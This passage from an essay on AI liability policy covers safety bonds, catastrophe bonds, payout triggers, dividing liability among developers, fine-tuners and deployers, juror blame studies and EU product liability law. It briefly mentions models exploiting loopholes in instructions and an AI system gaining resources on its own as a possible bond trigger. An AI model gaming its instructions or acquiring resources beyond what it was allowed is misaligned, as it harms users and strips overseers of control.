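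Refunds would greatly strengthen the incentive in the running example. If the regulator returned half of the $3 billion after checking the safeguards, the developer would save $90 million a year at a 6% return. Even a $500 million refund would save enough to cover the cost of the safeguards. The saving would also be certain, so it would influence even a developer that wrongly believed an accident was almost impossible.

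In *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (1993), Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy explain why governments can't use such bonds everywhere. Many companies can't raise the cash, and a government that holds the money may look for excuses to keep it. Bonds work best when there are few companies, the possible damage is well understood and reversible, and the activity has a clear end. Few companies develop frontier AI, but it doesn't meet the other conditions. For instance, once a developer lets anyone download a model, a regulator could never safely return the deposit.

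### Paying a surety

A surety, usually an insurance company, saves the developer from tying up the whole sum. It charges a yearly fee and has the right to recover from the developer whatever it pays out. This avoids much of the moral hazard of insurance, because the developer still owes the full amount.

Offshore oil bonds give a rough idea of the price. Oil companies must eventually remove their platforms, and the US government can demand a bond in case they go bankrupt first. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Risk Management, Financial Assurance and Loss Prevention Initial Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2023) uses rates from a 2018 study. The last column below applies those rates to a $3 billion bond and includes the cost of providing collateral, which is property or credit the surety can take if the company doesn't repay the surety.

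| Company's credit rating | Yearly fee | Collateral required | Yearly cost of a $3 billion bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| A− or better | 0.5–1% | None | $15–30 million |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 1–2% | 10% | $35–65 million |
| BB+ to B− | 2–3% | 25–35% | $73–108 million |
| CCC+ or worse | 5–7% | 50–75% | $176–249 million |

The bond could cost a top-rated company as little as a twelfth as much as a cash deposit, but a company with the worst rating would save almost nothing and might pay more.

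These rates depend on a company's credit rating, not on how safely it works. That is reasonable when the main danger is bankruptcy, but it would give an AI developer no extra reason to be careful. Suppose the surety pays $3 billion after the accident and has first claim on the developer's $2 billion. It would lose the remaining $1 billion. Without the safeguards, its expected loss is $20 million a year, which is more than the lowest fee in the table. The safeguards would halve that loss. If the surety lowered its fee by the full $10 million, the developer's total saving would rise from $20 million to $30 million, just enough to pay for the safeguards. If the fee depended on the credit rating instead, the saving would stay at $20 million and the developer would still decline them.

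Sureties watch their customers' finances. In 2025, two of them asked a court to make the oil company W&T Offshore hand over more than $100 million in collateral, according to the trade magazine Offshore (2025). The judge refused to order it immediately. Two other sureties had demanded $250 million before settling. W&T accused the sureties of colluding, The Texas Lawbook reports. The sureties' worry is understandable, since they may not recover what they pay out. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Surety Cannot Recover From Former Offshore Lessees* describes a surety that paid over $11 million after an oil company went bankrupt and then failed to recover it from the lease's earlier holders.

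The threat of having to post collateral may encourage a developer to stay solvent. But the developer is most likely to have to post it when short of cash, and doing so could take money away from safety work.

### How a bond requirement changed Texas's oil industry

The best evidence on whether bonds change behaviour also comes from oil and gas. When a well stops producing, its owner must plug it so that it doesn't pollute groundwater. If the owner goes out of business first, the well is orphaned and the state may have to plug it. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every producer to provide a bond or similar security. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied the results.

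The requirement took effect for each producer when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so producers couldn't choose a later one to gain time. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of producers that already needed a bond with that of producers that didn't yet. To check that a national trend hadn't caused the changes, Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana.

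The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives detailed results:

- The share of producers leaving the industry that year rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10%. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left. Among the largest fifth, 7% left, the same as the year before.
- Producers that left once the rule was fully in force abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease than those that had left earlier.
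- Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25%.
- Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% when compared with Louisiana.

As the judgment-proof theory predicts, small producers, which had the least to lose before the law, changed the most. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones, and that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

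Part of the improvement therefore came from careless producers closing down rather than becoming careful. A bond requirement for AI might similarly move the most dangerous work towards developers that could pay for an accident, whereas strict liability alone could move it towards developers that couldn't. The bond would also reduce the number of competitors and exclude some small developers that were careful but couldn't afford it.

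The study is weaker evidence about catastrophes. Sureties could check a driller's past violations and knew roughly the cost of plugging a well, but no AI developer has a record of catastrophes to check. Blowouts are the closest parallel to an AI accident, but Boomhower had to use statewide totals for them, which don't show which companies improved.

### Bonds that are too small

Texas requires bonds but still had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells by April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). Small bonds are probably one reason. During a review of the regulator, McFarland wrote in *RRC Sunset Review Part III* that a statute set the bond amounts and that legislators had last revised them in 1991. In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho found that in 11 of 13 states studied, the bond was too small to plug an average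 orphan well.

Even a bond that covered plugging a well would leave out most of the harm. Boomhower puts the damage from an orphan well at roughly $120,000, of which $109,000 is the risk to groundwater. An AI bond could have the same fault if legislators based it only on costs that are easy to measure, such as restoring damaged computers.

Companies also have a strong interest in keeping bonds small. A 2015 government audit found that bonds and other security covered less than 8% of the estimated $38.2 billion cost of removing offshore oil equipment. A 2024 rule would have required another $6.9 billion in security. Then the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026) proposed cutting the required security by about $6.2 billion, which would save companies around $485 million a year. The Bureau mainly argues that taxpayers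 have other protection because earlier owners of a lease remain liable. But the proposal would also base bonds on a cost estimate that has only an even chance of being high enough.

A fixed bond amount would become outdated much faster in AI, where the most capable models change several times a year. Legislators could let a regulator adjust the amount, but developers would then lobby the regulator.

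Companies can also avoid the cost of plugging a well by selling it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue companies, and that the new owners are less likely to plug them. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts typical plugging costs at $20,000 to $180,000 a well, so a company that expects to pay may be glad to give an old well away. An AI developer could similarly transfer a risky model to a company with few assets. The law could prevent this by keeping the developer's bond in force until the new owner provided an equal one.

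### Selling the risk to investors

A catastrophe bond raises money from people outside the AI industry. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Under Reti and Weil's proposal, a developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bond and keep investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, some or all of the money would pay damages and the investors would lose it. Otherwise, they would get it back when the bond ended. Victims could collect up to the amount of the bond even if the developer was bankrupt.

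Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. To accept such an uncertain risk, investors would demand that 2% plus another four to six times as much:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

For existing catastrophe bonds, the multiple has been roughly two to five. Reti and Weil also suppose that five leading developers would each pay about $10 million a year. That $50 million a year would support between $350 million and $500 million of cover for all five together.

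That is at most a sixth of the $3 billion threshold, and each developer's share would be at most $100 million. At these prices, $3 billion of cover for one developer would cost $300 million to $420 million a year, at least three times the harm the safeguards prevent. Reti and Weil think the whole market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if governments required the bonds and investors came to trust them.

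A much smaller bond could still change the developer's decision. The $3 billion threshold applies to money the developer would lose only in an accident, but it pays the coupon every year. Because investors charge five to seven times their expected loss, the coupon should fall substantially as safety improves. If the safeguards halved the expected loss to 1%, the coupon would fall to between 5% and 7%, and a developer that had been paying $10 million a year would save $5 million. The safeguards already save it $20 million in expected damages, so its total savings would be only $5 million less than their cost. If it had been paying $20 million a year, for $143 million to $200 million of cover, the safeguards would be worth their cost. Victims of the $10 billion accident would still gain little, because the bond would pay at most 2% of their losses.

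This works only if the coupon changes with the developer's actual safety. If it were fixed for three years, the developer could drop its safeguards the day after selling the bond and pay no more. Reti and Weil would therefore add a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices. They note that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have already developed tests that the index could use. But if the score captured only half of any improvement in safety, the developer would need twice as much cover to have the same incentive.

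Investors might also dislike the timing of their losses. A hurricane has little effect on share prices, but an AI catastrophe would probably reduce the value of technology companies, so bondholders would lose money on the bonds and their other investments at the same time. Reti and Weil suggest that bondholders could offset this by betting against technology shares. Bondholders who did so would lose less in a catastrophe, so they might put less effort into checking how safe the developer was.

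If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, Reti and Weil would take that as a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors didn't understand the bonds. A government that required the bonds for a licence would then be stopping frontier development without knowing which explanation was right.

### Letting developers define the disaster

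A separate proposal, for "AI risk bonds", concerns faults of current models, such as exploiting loopholes in instructions or repeatedly making false statements where accuracy matters. Before selling its bond, each developer would define the event that triggers a payout. The reasoning is that nobody can list in advance every way a model might misbehave, and that investors would demand a higher return if they thought a definition was weak.

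The economic model behind the proposal compares two ways to invest one unit of money. A safe asset returns r. The bond returns R, unless the AI system's effect on the world is at or below a harmful level, τ, in which case the investor loses everything. Let p be the probability of that loss and a the strength of the investor's dislike of risk. The two investments are equally attractive when:

1 − e<sup>−ar</sup> = (1 − p)(1 − e<sup>−aR</sup>)

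A developer that makes serious harm less likely can pay investors less, because a lower p means a lower R. Publishing more about the system can also reduce R by making the system's behaviour more predictable, if investors expect the average outcome to be better than τ.

But p, the yearly chance of a payout, also falls if the developer defines the event that triggers payment so narrowly that it hardly ever happens. Suppose a $500 million bond has a 2% chance of paying out each year under a fair definition and a 0.1% chance under a narrow one. The narrow definition cuts investors' expected loss from $10 million a year to $500,000, so they would accept a lower return. The developer would save money without making anything safer, and victims would lose most of their protection. Investors would demand a higher return for a vague definition, since they might have to pay out unexpectedly, but they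 have no reason to do so for a narrow one.

The proposal relies on auditors to catch weak definitions. They would rate each developer's risk management and the credibility of its payout event. A neutral body could assign auditors in rotation from an approved list. Investors could then compare ratings and returns, much as they do when lending to ordinary companies. However, the auditors would certify that a developer followed good procedures without predicting how often its model would fail. Investors would still struggle to compare two bonds that covered different events. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by writing a minimum definition that every bond had to meet and letting investors set the price.

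### Choosing what triggers a payout

Reti and Weil consider court judgments, measured events and industry-wide losses as possible triggers. A court judgment is likely to be accurate, but victims might wait years for it, and investors wouldn't know whether they would get their money back. Like liability insurance, a bond triggered by a judgment would also pay nothing to victims who had no legal claim or couldn't prove one.

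A measured event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own, could release money much sooner. But it is hard to choose an event that reliably accompanies the harm. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the World Bank's pandemic bonds, sold in 2017, paid nothing because they also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. A developer might also learn to prevent the measured event without preventing the harm, as with the patch that suppresses near misses.

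An industry-wide trigger would release money once total losses from AI passed a set amount. Victims wouldn't have to trace the accident to one company, which would help when nobody knows whose model was responsible. But developers would have much less incentive to be careful. If five equally risky developers shared a trigger, safeguards that halved one developer's risk would reduce the chance of a payout by only about a tenth. On a coupon of $10 million a year, that developer would save about $1 million instead of $5 million. A surcharge based on each developer's safety score could restore some of the incentive.

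Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a measured event would move the money into a protected account and victims would receive it once a court had confirmed that the developer was liable. This would secure the money quickly, but victims would wait as long as under a court trigger. The bond could pay out a small part immediately for urgent needs, as nuclear insurers did for families who left their homes after Three Mile Island. Its terms would then have to specify whether the investors or the developer would bear those payments if the court later found the developer not liable.

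## Working out which company can prevent the harm most cheaply

Another company can sometimes prevent an accident more cheaply than the developer can. When the travel chatbot cancelled the guesthouse's bookings, the developer could have trained the model to ask for confirmation whenever two names nearly matched. The fine-tuner could have tested the model on hotels with similar names. The cheapest option would probably have been for the travel agency to require an employee to approve any batch of cancellations.

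### What each company can do

In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the information scientist Benjamin Laufer describes software that summarises doctors' notes. The developer of the underlying model chooses its training, general tests, safeguards and documentation. The medical software company decides how to adapt the model, how to test it on clinical work, whether a person reviews the summaries and how to watch for errors. The developer can't foresee every clinical use, and the software company can't easily find weaknesses in the original model.

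That software company is both fine-tuner and deployer. The table separates the two roles.

| Company | What it can do | What it usually can't know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train the model to behave safely, test it before release, and watch for misuse if it hosts the model | Every use that customers will find for the model |
| Fine-tuner | Weaken or repair safeguards by training the model further, and test the new version | Hidden weaknesses in the original model |
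| Deployer | Choose the task, what the model has permission to do, and which actions need a person's approval | How the other companies trained and tested the model |

A fine-tuner can undo the developer's work by accident. If the developer trained its model to stop before cancelling several bookings at once, and the fine-tuner then trained it to finish customers' requests quickly, the model might no longer stop. The fine-tuner could fix this more cheaply than the developer, which may never see the altered version.

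### The cheapest-preventer principle

A long-standing idea in law and economics is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. An early legal version appears in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. *Tort Law's Sleight of Hand* quotes Justice Roger Traynor's statement in the case that responsibility should lie "wherever it will most effectively reduce the hazards" of defective products. Manufacturers can foresee and guard against some dangers that the public can't.

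The AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, applies the principle to users' mistakes. Pilots of one aircraft kept retracting the landing gear as they landed, because its lever was next to an identical one for the flaps. Attaching a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever solved the problem. Any one pilot could have avoided the mistake by paying attention, but over many landings somebody was bound to make it, so the designer could prevent it more cheaply than the pilots could.

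Wentworth also cites factory accidents. Workers once bore most of the cost of their injuries, until workers' compensation laws made employers pay a set amount for each injury, regardless of fault. Employers then fitted safety devices to machines and pushed workers to use them, and accident rates fell. Unlike Boomhower's study of Texas oil producers, this example has no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from liability.

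Which company can prevent the harm most cheaply depends on the accident. In the guesthouse case it was probably the travel agency, but a travel agency could do little about a model that tends to break into other companies' computers. The principle is also harder to apply when more than one company should act. A reader who replied to Wentworth pointed out that a manufacturer and a victim may both have precautions worth taking, and that strict liability for one removes the other's incentive to take them.

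### An accident that two companies should prevent

Suppose an AI agent has a 4% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm to strangers, an expected loss of $4 million. The developer could fix a weakness in the model for $1.2 million a year, which would remove two percentage points of the risk. The deployer could have employees check the agent's riskiest actions for $0.6 million a year, which would remove one point. The fix would prevent $2 million of expected harm a year and the checks would prevent $1 million, so both are worthwhile. Neither company can reduce the risk more cheaply than the other, because each would spend $0.6 million per percentage point.

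If a court always divides the damages equally, neither company acts. The fix would save the developer $1 million and the check would save the deployer $0.5 million, but in each case the saving is less than the cost. No other fixed split would get both companies to act, because each must bear at least 60% of the loss before the fix or check is worth paying for.

The law can get both companies to take precautions by making liability depend on whether the deployer ran its check. The deployer pays the whole $100 million if it skipped the check, and the developer pays otherwise. Even if the developer has made its fix, a deployer that skips the check has a 2% chance of owing $100 million, so it spends $0.6 million on the check to avoid an expected cost of $2 million. The developer then expects to pay for any accident. Its fix cuts the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%, which lowers its expected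 liability by $2 million, so it makes the fix.

| Who pays the $100 million | Developer's fix | Deployer's check | Yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays half | No | No | $4 million |
| The deployer alone | No | Yes | $3.6 million |
| The developer alone | Yes | No | $3.2 million |
| The deployer if it skipped its check, otherwise the developer | Yes | Yes | $2.8 million |

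The last column is the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm that remains, assuming both companies can pay and make no deal with each other.

The rule works only if a court can tell whether the deployer carried out its check. Records would show that an employee approved each action, but not whether the employee read it first. The court must also require only useful checks, because a deployer facing an expected liability of $2 million would spend $0.6 million on a required check even if it caught nothing.

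The rule fails if the deployer has only $10 million in reachable assets. Skipping the check then costs it at most $400,000 a year in expected damages, so it skips the check. The developer owes nothing when the deployer skips the check, so it drops the fix too. The yearly cost to society returns to $4 million, and after an accident the victims collect only a tenth of their loss. If the developer did make the fix, the deployer would still need at least $30 million in reachable assets for the check to be worth its cost.

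Hay and Spier argue in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* that users who can pay for the harm they cause should bear all of it. If users have limited assets and are otherwise alike, the manufacturer should pay whatever they can't. In the example, the developer would be liable for the $90 million the deployer can't pay. It would then make its fix, because doing so would save it $1.8 million a year, but the deployer would still skip its check.

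Deployers differ in practice, however. Hay and Spier find that the rule distorts the product's safety when some users are richer than others. It also distorts how much the manufacturer sells when the users who value the product most are especially likely, or unlikely, to cause harm. In either case, making only the users liable may be better.

### When contracts undo the legal split

Companies can also rearrange liability by contract. Wentworth gives the example of a steam railway whose sparks set fire to a farmer's crops. The cheapest remedy might be for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily. If the law makes the railway pay for fires, the railway can pay the farmer to plant clover. According to the Coase theorem, if bargaining costs nothing and everyone makes the best available deal, people will take the same precautions whoever is liable, and the law affects only who pays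 whom.

A deal of this kind would make the half-and-half rule work. If neither company acts, each expects to pay $2 million a year. If both act, the developer's total cost falls to $1.7 million and the deployer's to $1.1 million, so both would sign a contract that required the two precautions. They need the contract because each would save a little more if only the other acted.

The deal works only if each company can tell whether the other has kept its promise. The developer can ask for the deployer's approval records, but the deployer may have no way to check whether the developer fixed the model.

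A contract can also undermine a good rule when the deployer can't see whether the developer has fixed the model. Suppose the rule that made both companies act is in place, but the developer's standard terms require the deployer to cover all damages even when the deployer made its check. The deployer would pay up to $2 million a year extra for the fix if it could see it, but since it can't, it won't pay extra and the developer leaves the model as it is.

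Take-it-or-leave-it terms don't necessarily cause this problem by themselves. The developer could offer to stay liable and charge more, and a deployer that understood the risk would accept. But a small travel agency is unlikely to work out its share of a 4% risk from a page of standard terms, or to have lawyers who could renegotiate them, so the developer has little to gain from making that offer.

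Some developers offer to take on liability. In September 2023, Microsoft said it would protect paying customers against copyright claims over material its AI generated. De Chiara, Manna and Singh suggest in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (2026) that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to preventing infringement, since it will pay if it fails.

Contracts can't solve the problem of a deployer with too few assets, because the companies bargain over what they will pay, not what victims will lose. If only the deployer with $10 million is liable, the two companies together can lose no more than $10 million. Taking both precautions would save them a total of $300,000 a year and cost $1.8 million, so they have no reason to make a deal.

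If the developer must cover the shortfall, a deal becomes worthwhile again, because once the developer has made its fix, the deployer's check saves the two companies $1 million a year and costs $0.6 million. The developer could give a discount to deployers that do the check, or design the agent to wait for a person's approval.

### Safety rules that let the developer do less

Governments can also require precautions directly. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) study what happens when such a rule applies to only part of the chain. In their economic model, a developer decides how much to invest in an AI system's safety and performance. A second company then adapts the system for a particular industry and can add to both. Safety and performance bring in revenue, which the companies share in fixed proportions. A regulator can set a minimum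 level of safety for either company or for both.

An earlier version, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), includes a simple case with safety alone. Let s be the level of safety that the developer reaches and t the final level. If the companies share revenue equally, their profits are:

developer: t/2 − s<sup>2</sup>

second company: t/2 − (t − s)<sup>2</sup>

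Without any rule, each company adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5. Suppose a regulator requires the second company to reach 0.49, slightly less than the two were already achieving together. The developer can then choose to invest nothing, because the second company still makes a tiny profit by doing all the work and would earn nothing if it dropped out.

| Rule | Developer's level (s) | Final level (t) | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
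|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Second company must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and second company 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this case safety falls only slightly, while the second company loses nearly all its profit. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 would backfire in the same way, so safety could fall by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues find that when the developer keeps a bigger share of the revenue, more rules backfire and safety falls further.

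In Fast Company, Laufer compares this to a law that made restaurants inspect every ingredient but required nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers could relax their quality controls, knowing that every restaurant would check the ingredients at the end.

The table's last row shows a better outcome, in which safety doubles and both companies make more money. Both have to invest more to get there, but neither can rely on the other to do so, which is also why the half-and-half rule fails without a contract. Minimum standards for both companies solve this problem.

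In the published paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rules backfire whenever costs rise with the square of investment and the companies would have invested in both safety and performance anyway. A rule can't backfire if it applies only to the developer, or if it requires more safety than the companies would have provided without it. They also simulated almost 50,000 cases in which the companies could negotiate how to share revenue. Few rules backfired, and those that did reduced safety only modestly. Rules that made both companies better off were more common.

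This is a good argument against setting low standards for deployers alone, but it applies less well to harm to strangers. In the model, companies invest in safety partly because customers will pay for it. If travellers won't pay to protect guesthouses from mistaken cancellations, companies would provide little of that protection without a rule, so a weak rule couldn't reduce it much. Laufer and colleagues present their results as possibilities rather than measurements, and warn against using the model to choose between liability and taxes.

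### Who should pay for hallucinations

De Chiara and colleagues compare liability rules for AI hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. In their economic model, an expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe option, perhaps an established drug, and a risky one such as surgery, which could seriously harm the patient. The expert, whom they call the operator, can ask an AI for advice.

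The model's advice is always right when it is sound, and no more reliable than a coin toss when it is hallucinated. The operator can pay to check the advice, but a check catches only some hallucinations. The developer can spend money to make hallucinations rarer, but nobody outside the company can see whether it has done so.

If the operator is liable, it decides correctly when to check and when to take the risk, because it bears the patient's loss. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it owes no damages and customers won't pay extra for an improvement they can't see.

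If the developer is liable, it invests in preventing harm, but the operator often checks too little and takes too many risks. An operator who worries about reputation may instead use the AI too little. For example, a doctor who expects not to check the AI's advice, but who would be blamed for a failed operation, may avoid the AI even when using it would be worthwhile.

The operator's checks also affect the developer's incentive. Let q be the chance that the risky option would cause harm, H the size of the harm, and m the chance that a check catches a hallucination. A liable developer improves accuracy until the next unit of improvement costs:

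qH/2 if it expects the operator not to check

(1 − m)qH/2 if it expects a check

If another company's checks catch 80% of hallucinations, the developer's incentive to improve accuracy falls by 80%. Better checks can therefore lead the developer to make its model less accurate than would be best overall.

Operator liability can be the better rule only if it leads the operator to make worthwhile checks, which happens when the AI is good enough to use but too unreliable to trust unchecked. In De Chiara and colleagues' illustrative example, operator liability is better if the AI gives sound advice between about 14% and 65% of the time before the developer invests in improving it. Below that range, nobody would use the AI under either rule. Above it, the developer's investment is worth more than the operator's checks, so the developer should be liable. The best rule may therefore change as the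 technology improves.

They also examine the rule from the two-company example, under which the operator pays unless it checked. In many cases this rule leads the operator to check and the developer to invest, so operator liability is best in fewer cases. But operators check more than they should, sometimes only to shift liability to the developer. If the AI is already so accurate that the operator doesn't check even under this rule, the developer never pays and so stops investing. Splitting liability in fixed shares gives each company part of the right incentive, and the best shares depend on whether the checks or the investment matter more.

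Most of this argument depends on customers being unable to see how accurate an AI is. If they could, they would pay more for a more accurate one, and deployer liability would lead both sides to make the right choices. Reliable public tests could therefore strengthen the case for holding deployers liable, at least for errors that tests can measure.

Both analyses leave out much of what makes harm to strangers hard to deter. De Chiara and colleagues assume that both sides can pay in full, and acknowledge that the best rule would change if either couldn't. They include only one developer and no contracts that depend on whether harm occurs. Laufer and colleagues' model has no victims or courts, and its second company can only add safety, so it can't represent a fine-tuner that weakens safeguards. Neither model has a separate fine-tuner and deployer, or harm that nobody traces. The models are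 therefore more useful for everyday errors than for catastrophes.

### When the user means to do harm

Sometimes the person who could most cheaply prevent the harm is the one who wants to cause it. In *Liability regimes for AI*, Erdil (2024) gives the example of a school shooting. The law could make the shooter, the gun shop or the manufacturer pay. If they all had enough money to cover the damages, the choice would matter little, because contracts could spread the cost. For example, a liable shop could require buyers to insure themselves against committing a crime with the gun, and insurers would charge dangerous buyers more or turn them away.

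But most school shooters are judgment-proof, and a law that required gun owners to carry insurance wouldn't help if the shooter stole the gun.

Erdil concludes that liability should depend on how much harm a product can do. If it could cause far more harm than its users could pay for, the biggest company involved in making it should be liable, and can pass on some of the cost by contract. Otherwise, liability should fall on whoever can do most to reduce the risk directly, usually the user. Disputes about AI liability are therefore largely disputes about how dangerous AI is. Erdil concedes that the rule for dangerous products favours large companies and could leave fewer competitors.

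In the two-company example, that rule would make the developer pay for all the harm. The developer would make its own fix and could pay the deployer to run its check. The developer couldn't make a similar deal with a criminal who was hiding a plan.

Another reply to Wentworth objects to making manufacturers pay for deliberate misuse. A user can avoid committing a crime at no cost, whereas a designer has to outwit an opponent who can adapt to each new safeguard. A single attack could also bankrupt a company whose product did much more good than harm. Wentworth suggests the manufacturer should pay the victims and then recover what it can from the culprit, who would still bear the cost of small crimes. One reader asked whether, under this rule, the attacks of 11 September 2001 should have bankrupted Boeing, which made the hijacked planes.

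A developer that hosts its model can refuse a suspicious request, whereas Boeing could not have stopped a hijacker after selling the plane. If the only person liable were a user who can't pay damages, the developer would have no reason to refuse. The case for making the developer cover what the user can't pay is therefore strongest where the developer could have detected the misuse cheaply, and weakest where the model gave the criminal no real help.

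## Writing the rules that divide liability among developer, fine-tuner and deployer

Making a rich developer cover what a poor user can't pay is one way to divide a loss. Legislators have four basic rules to choose from:

- All liability falls on one company, usually the developer.
- Victims can collect the whole loss from any liable company, which can then recover the others' shares. Lawyers call this joint and several liability with contribution.
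- Each company pays only for its own share of the fault.
- Liability moves from the developer to the fine-tuner once the fine-tuner has changed the model substantially.

The choice matters most when a company has little money. Suppose an AI agent does $100 million of harm to strangers. A court puts 50% of the fault on a rich developer, 30% on the fine-tuner and 20% on the deployer, but the fine-tuner and the deployer can pay only $10 million each.

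| Rule | What victims must prove about the companies | Who bears a company's insolvency | What the developer pays in the end | What victims never recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the developer | Its model caused the harm | Victims, if the developer fails | $100 million | Nothing |
| Joint and several, with contribution | At least one company that can pay is liable | The other liable companies | $80 million | Nothing |
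| Shares by fault | The fault of each company | Victims | $50 million | $30 million |
| Transfer after a substantial change | The fine-tuner's change caused the harm | Victims, if the fine-tuner fails | Nothing | $90 million |

Under any of these rules, the law may also require proof of carelessness or a defect.

Joint and several liability can also influence the developer in the running example, which has only $2 billion to pay for a $10 billion accident. If a much richer deployer were also liable, victims would collect $2 billion from the developer and $8 billion from the deployer. The safeguards would still save the developer only $20 million a year, but they would save the deployer $80 million. The deployer could pay the $30 million for them itself, or refuse to buy a model without them. If 100 rich deployers shared the risk equally, each would save just $800,000, and none would pay for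 the safeguards on its own. A deployer that owed nothing after taking reasonable care would have no reason to pay for them either.

The usual objection to joint and several liability is that a company can owe far more than its share of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a victim who loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault. A rich defendant that is also 1% at fault could owe the other $99,000. Many American states therefore apply the rule only to defendants with at least 50% or 51% of the fault. Others divide an insolvent defendant's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. A California court did this in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), where two solvent defendants who were 10% and 40% at fault paid 20% and 80%.

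A 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions about people divides liability by fault. In the discrimination cases it covers, courts divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed.

### How jurors divide the blame

When liability is divided by fault, jurors choose each party's percentage, and some want to blame the AI. Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign that blame when the law doesn't let them assign it to an AI. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't be legally at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants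 learned how a legal rule would turn their percentages into money, and could revise them.

36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one story. When the AI was removed as a party, that blame often didn't shift to the company. Participants had assigned some fault to the AI in 97 answers, and in 71 of those they then gave a larger share to the user, the victim or both. Some of this increase is arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. But in 26 of 95 answers (27%), the user or the victim received more blame than a proportional increase would explain.

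One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, the split became 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. If the loss were $100,000 and the user had no money, the victim would collect $30,000 if each defendant owed only its own share, and $75,000 under joint and several liability. If the company had taken on all of the AI's 15%, the victim would have collected $55,000 even if each defendant owed only its own share.

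Participants rarely changed their percentages to get a particular result. After they learned of a rule with a sharp threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Across all the rules tested, learning of the threshold raised by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6) the share of answers on the side that favoured the victim. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI jointly and severally liable without leading jurors to invent fault so that a rich company pays.

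That conclusion needs more evidence. For joint and several liability alone, the estimate ranged from a 6.4-point fall to a 7.5-point rise, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. Participants also decided alone, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and argue with one another. The finding about blame is stronger, but the company had no causal role in two of the stories, so shifting the AI's share of the blame to someone else in those stories wasn't necessarily a mistake. The study treats the developer and deployer as one company, so it can't show how jurors would divide fault between them.

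Jurors are less likely to blame the victim when the victim is a stranger, such as a guesthouse owner who received a mistaken cancellation and did nothing to cause it. The larger danger for strangers is that jurors will shift the AI's share of the fault to a user who can't pay.

### Component makers and modifiers in EU law

The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), imposes joint and several liability. If a company builds a chatbot on a defective model and the chatbot injures someone, the victim can claim the full amount from either the company, as manufacturer of the chatbot, or the model's developer, as manufacturer of a defective component. Whoever pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law. A company that puts its own name on someone else's product also counts as a manufacturer, so a travel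 agency that relabels a developer's chatbot becomes liable too.

A component's developer has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or from the product maker's instructions. The fact that someone else contributed to the harm, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness in the model, is not a defence by itself.

If one liable company is insolvent, the others must cover its share. If none can pay, EU countries may set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money.

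The directive also has a rule for companies that change a product. Anyone who substantially modifies it outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
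- It creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

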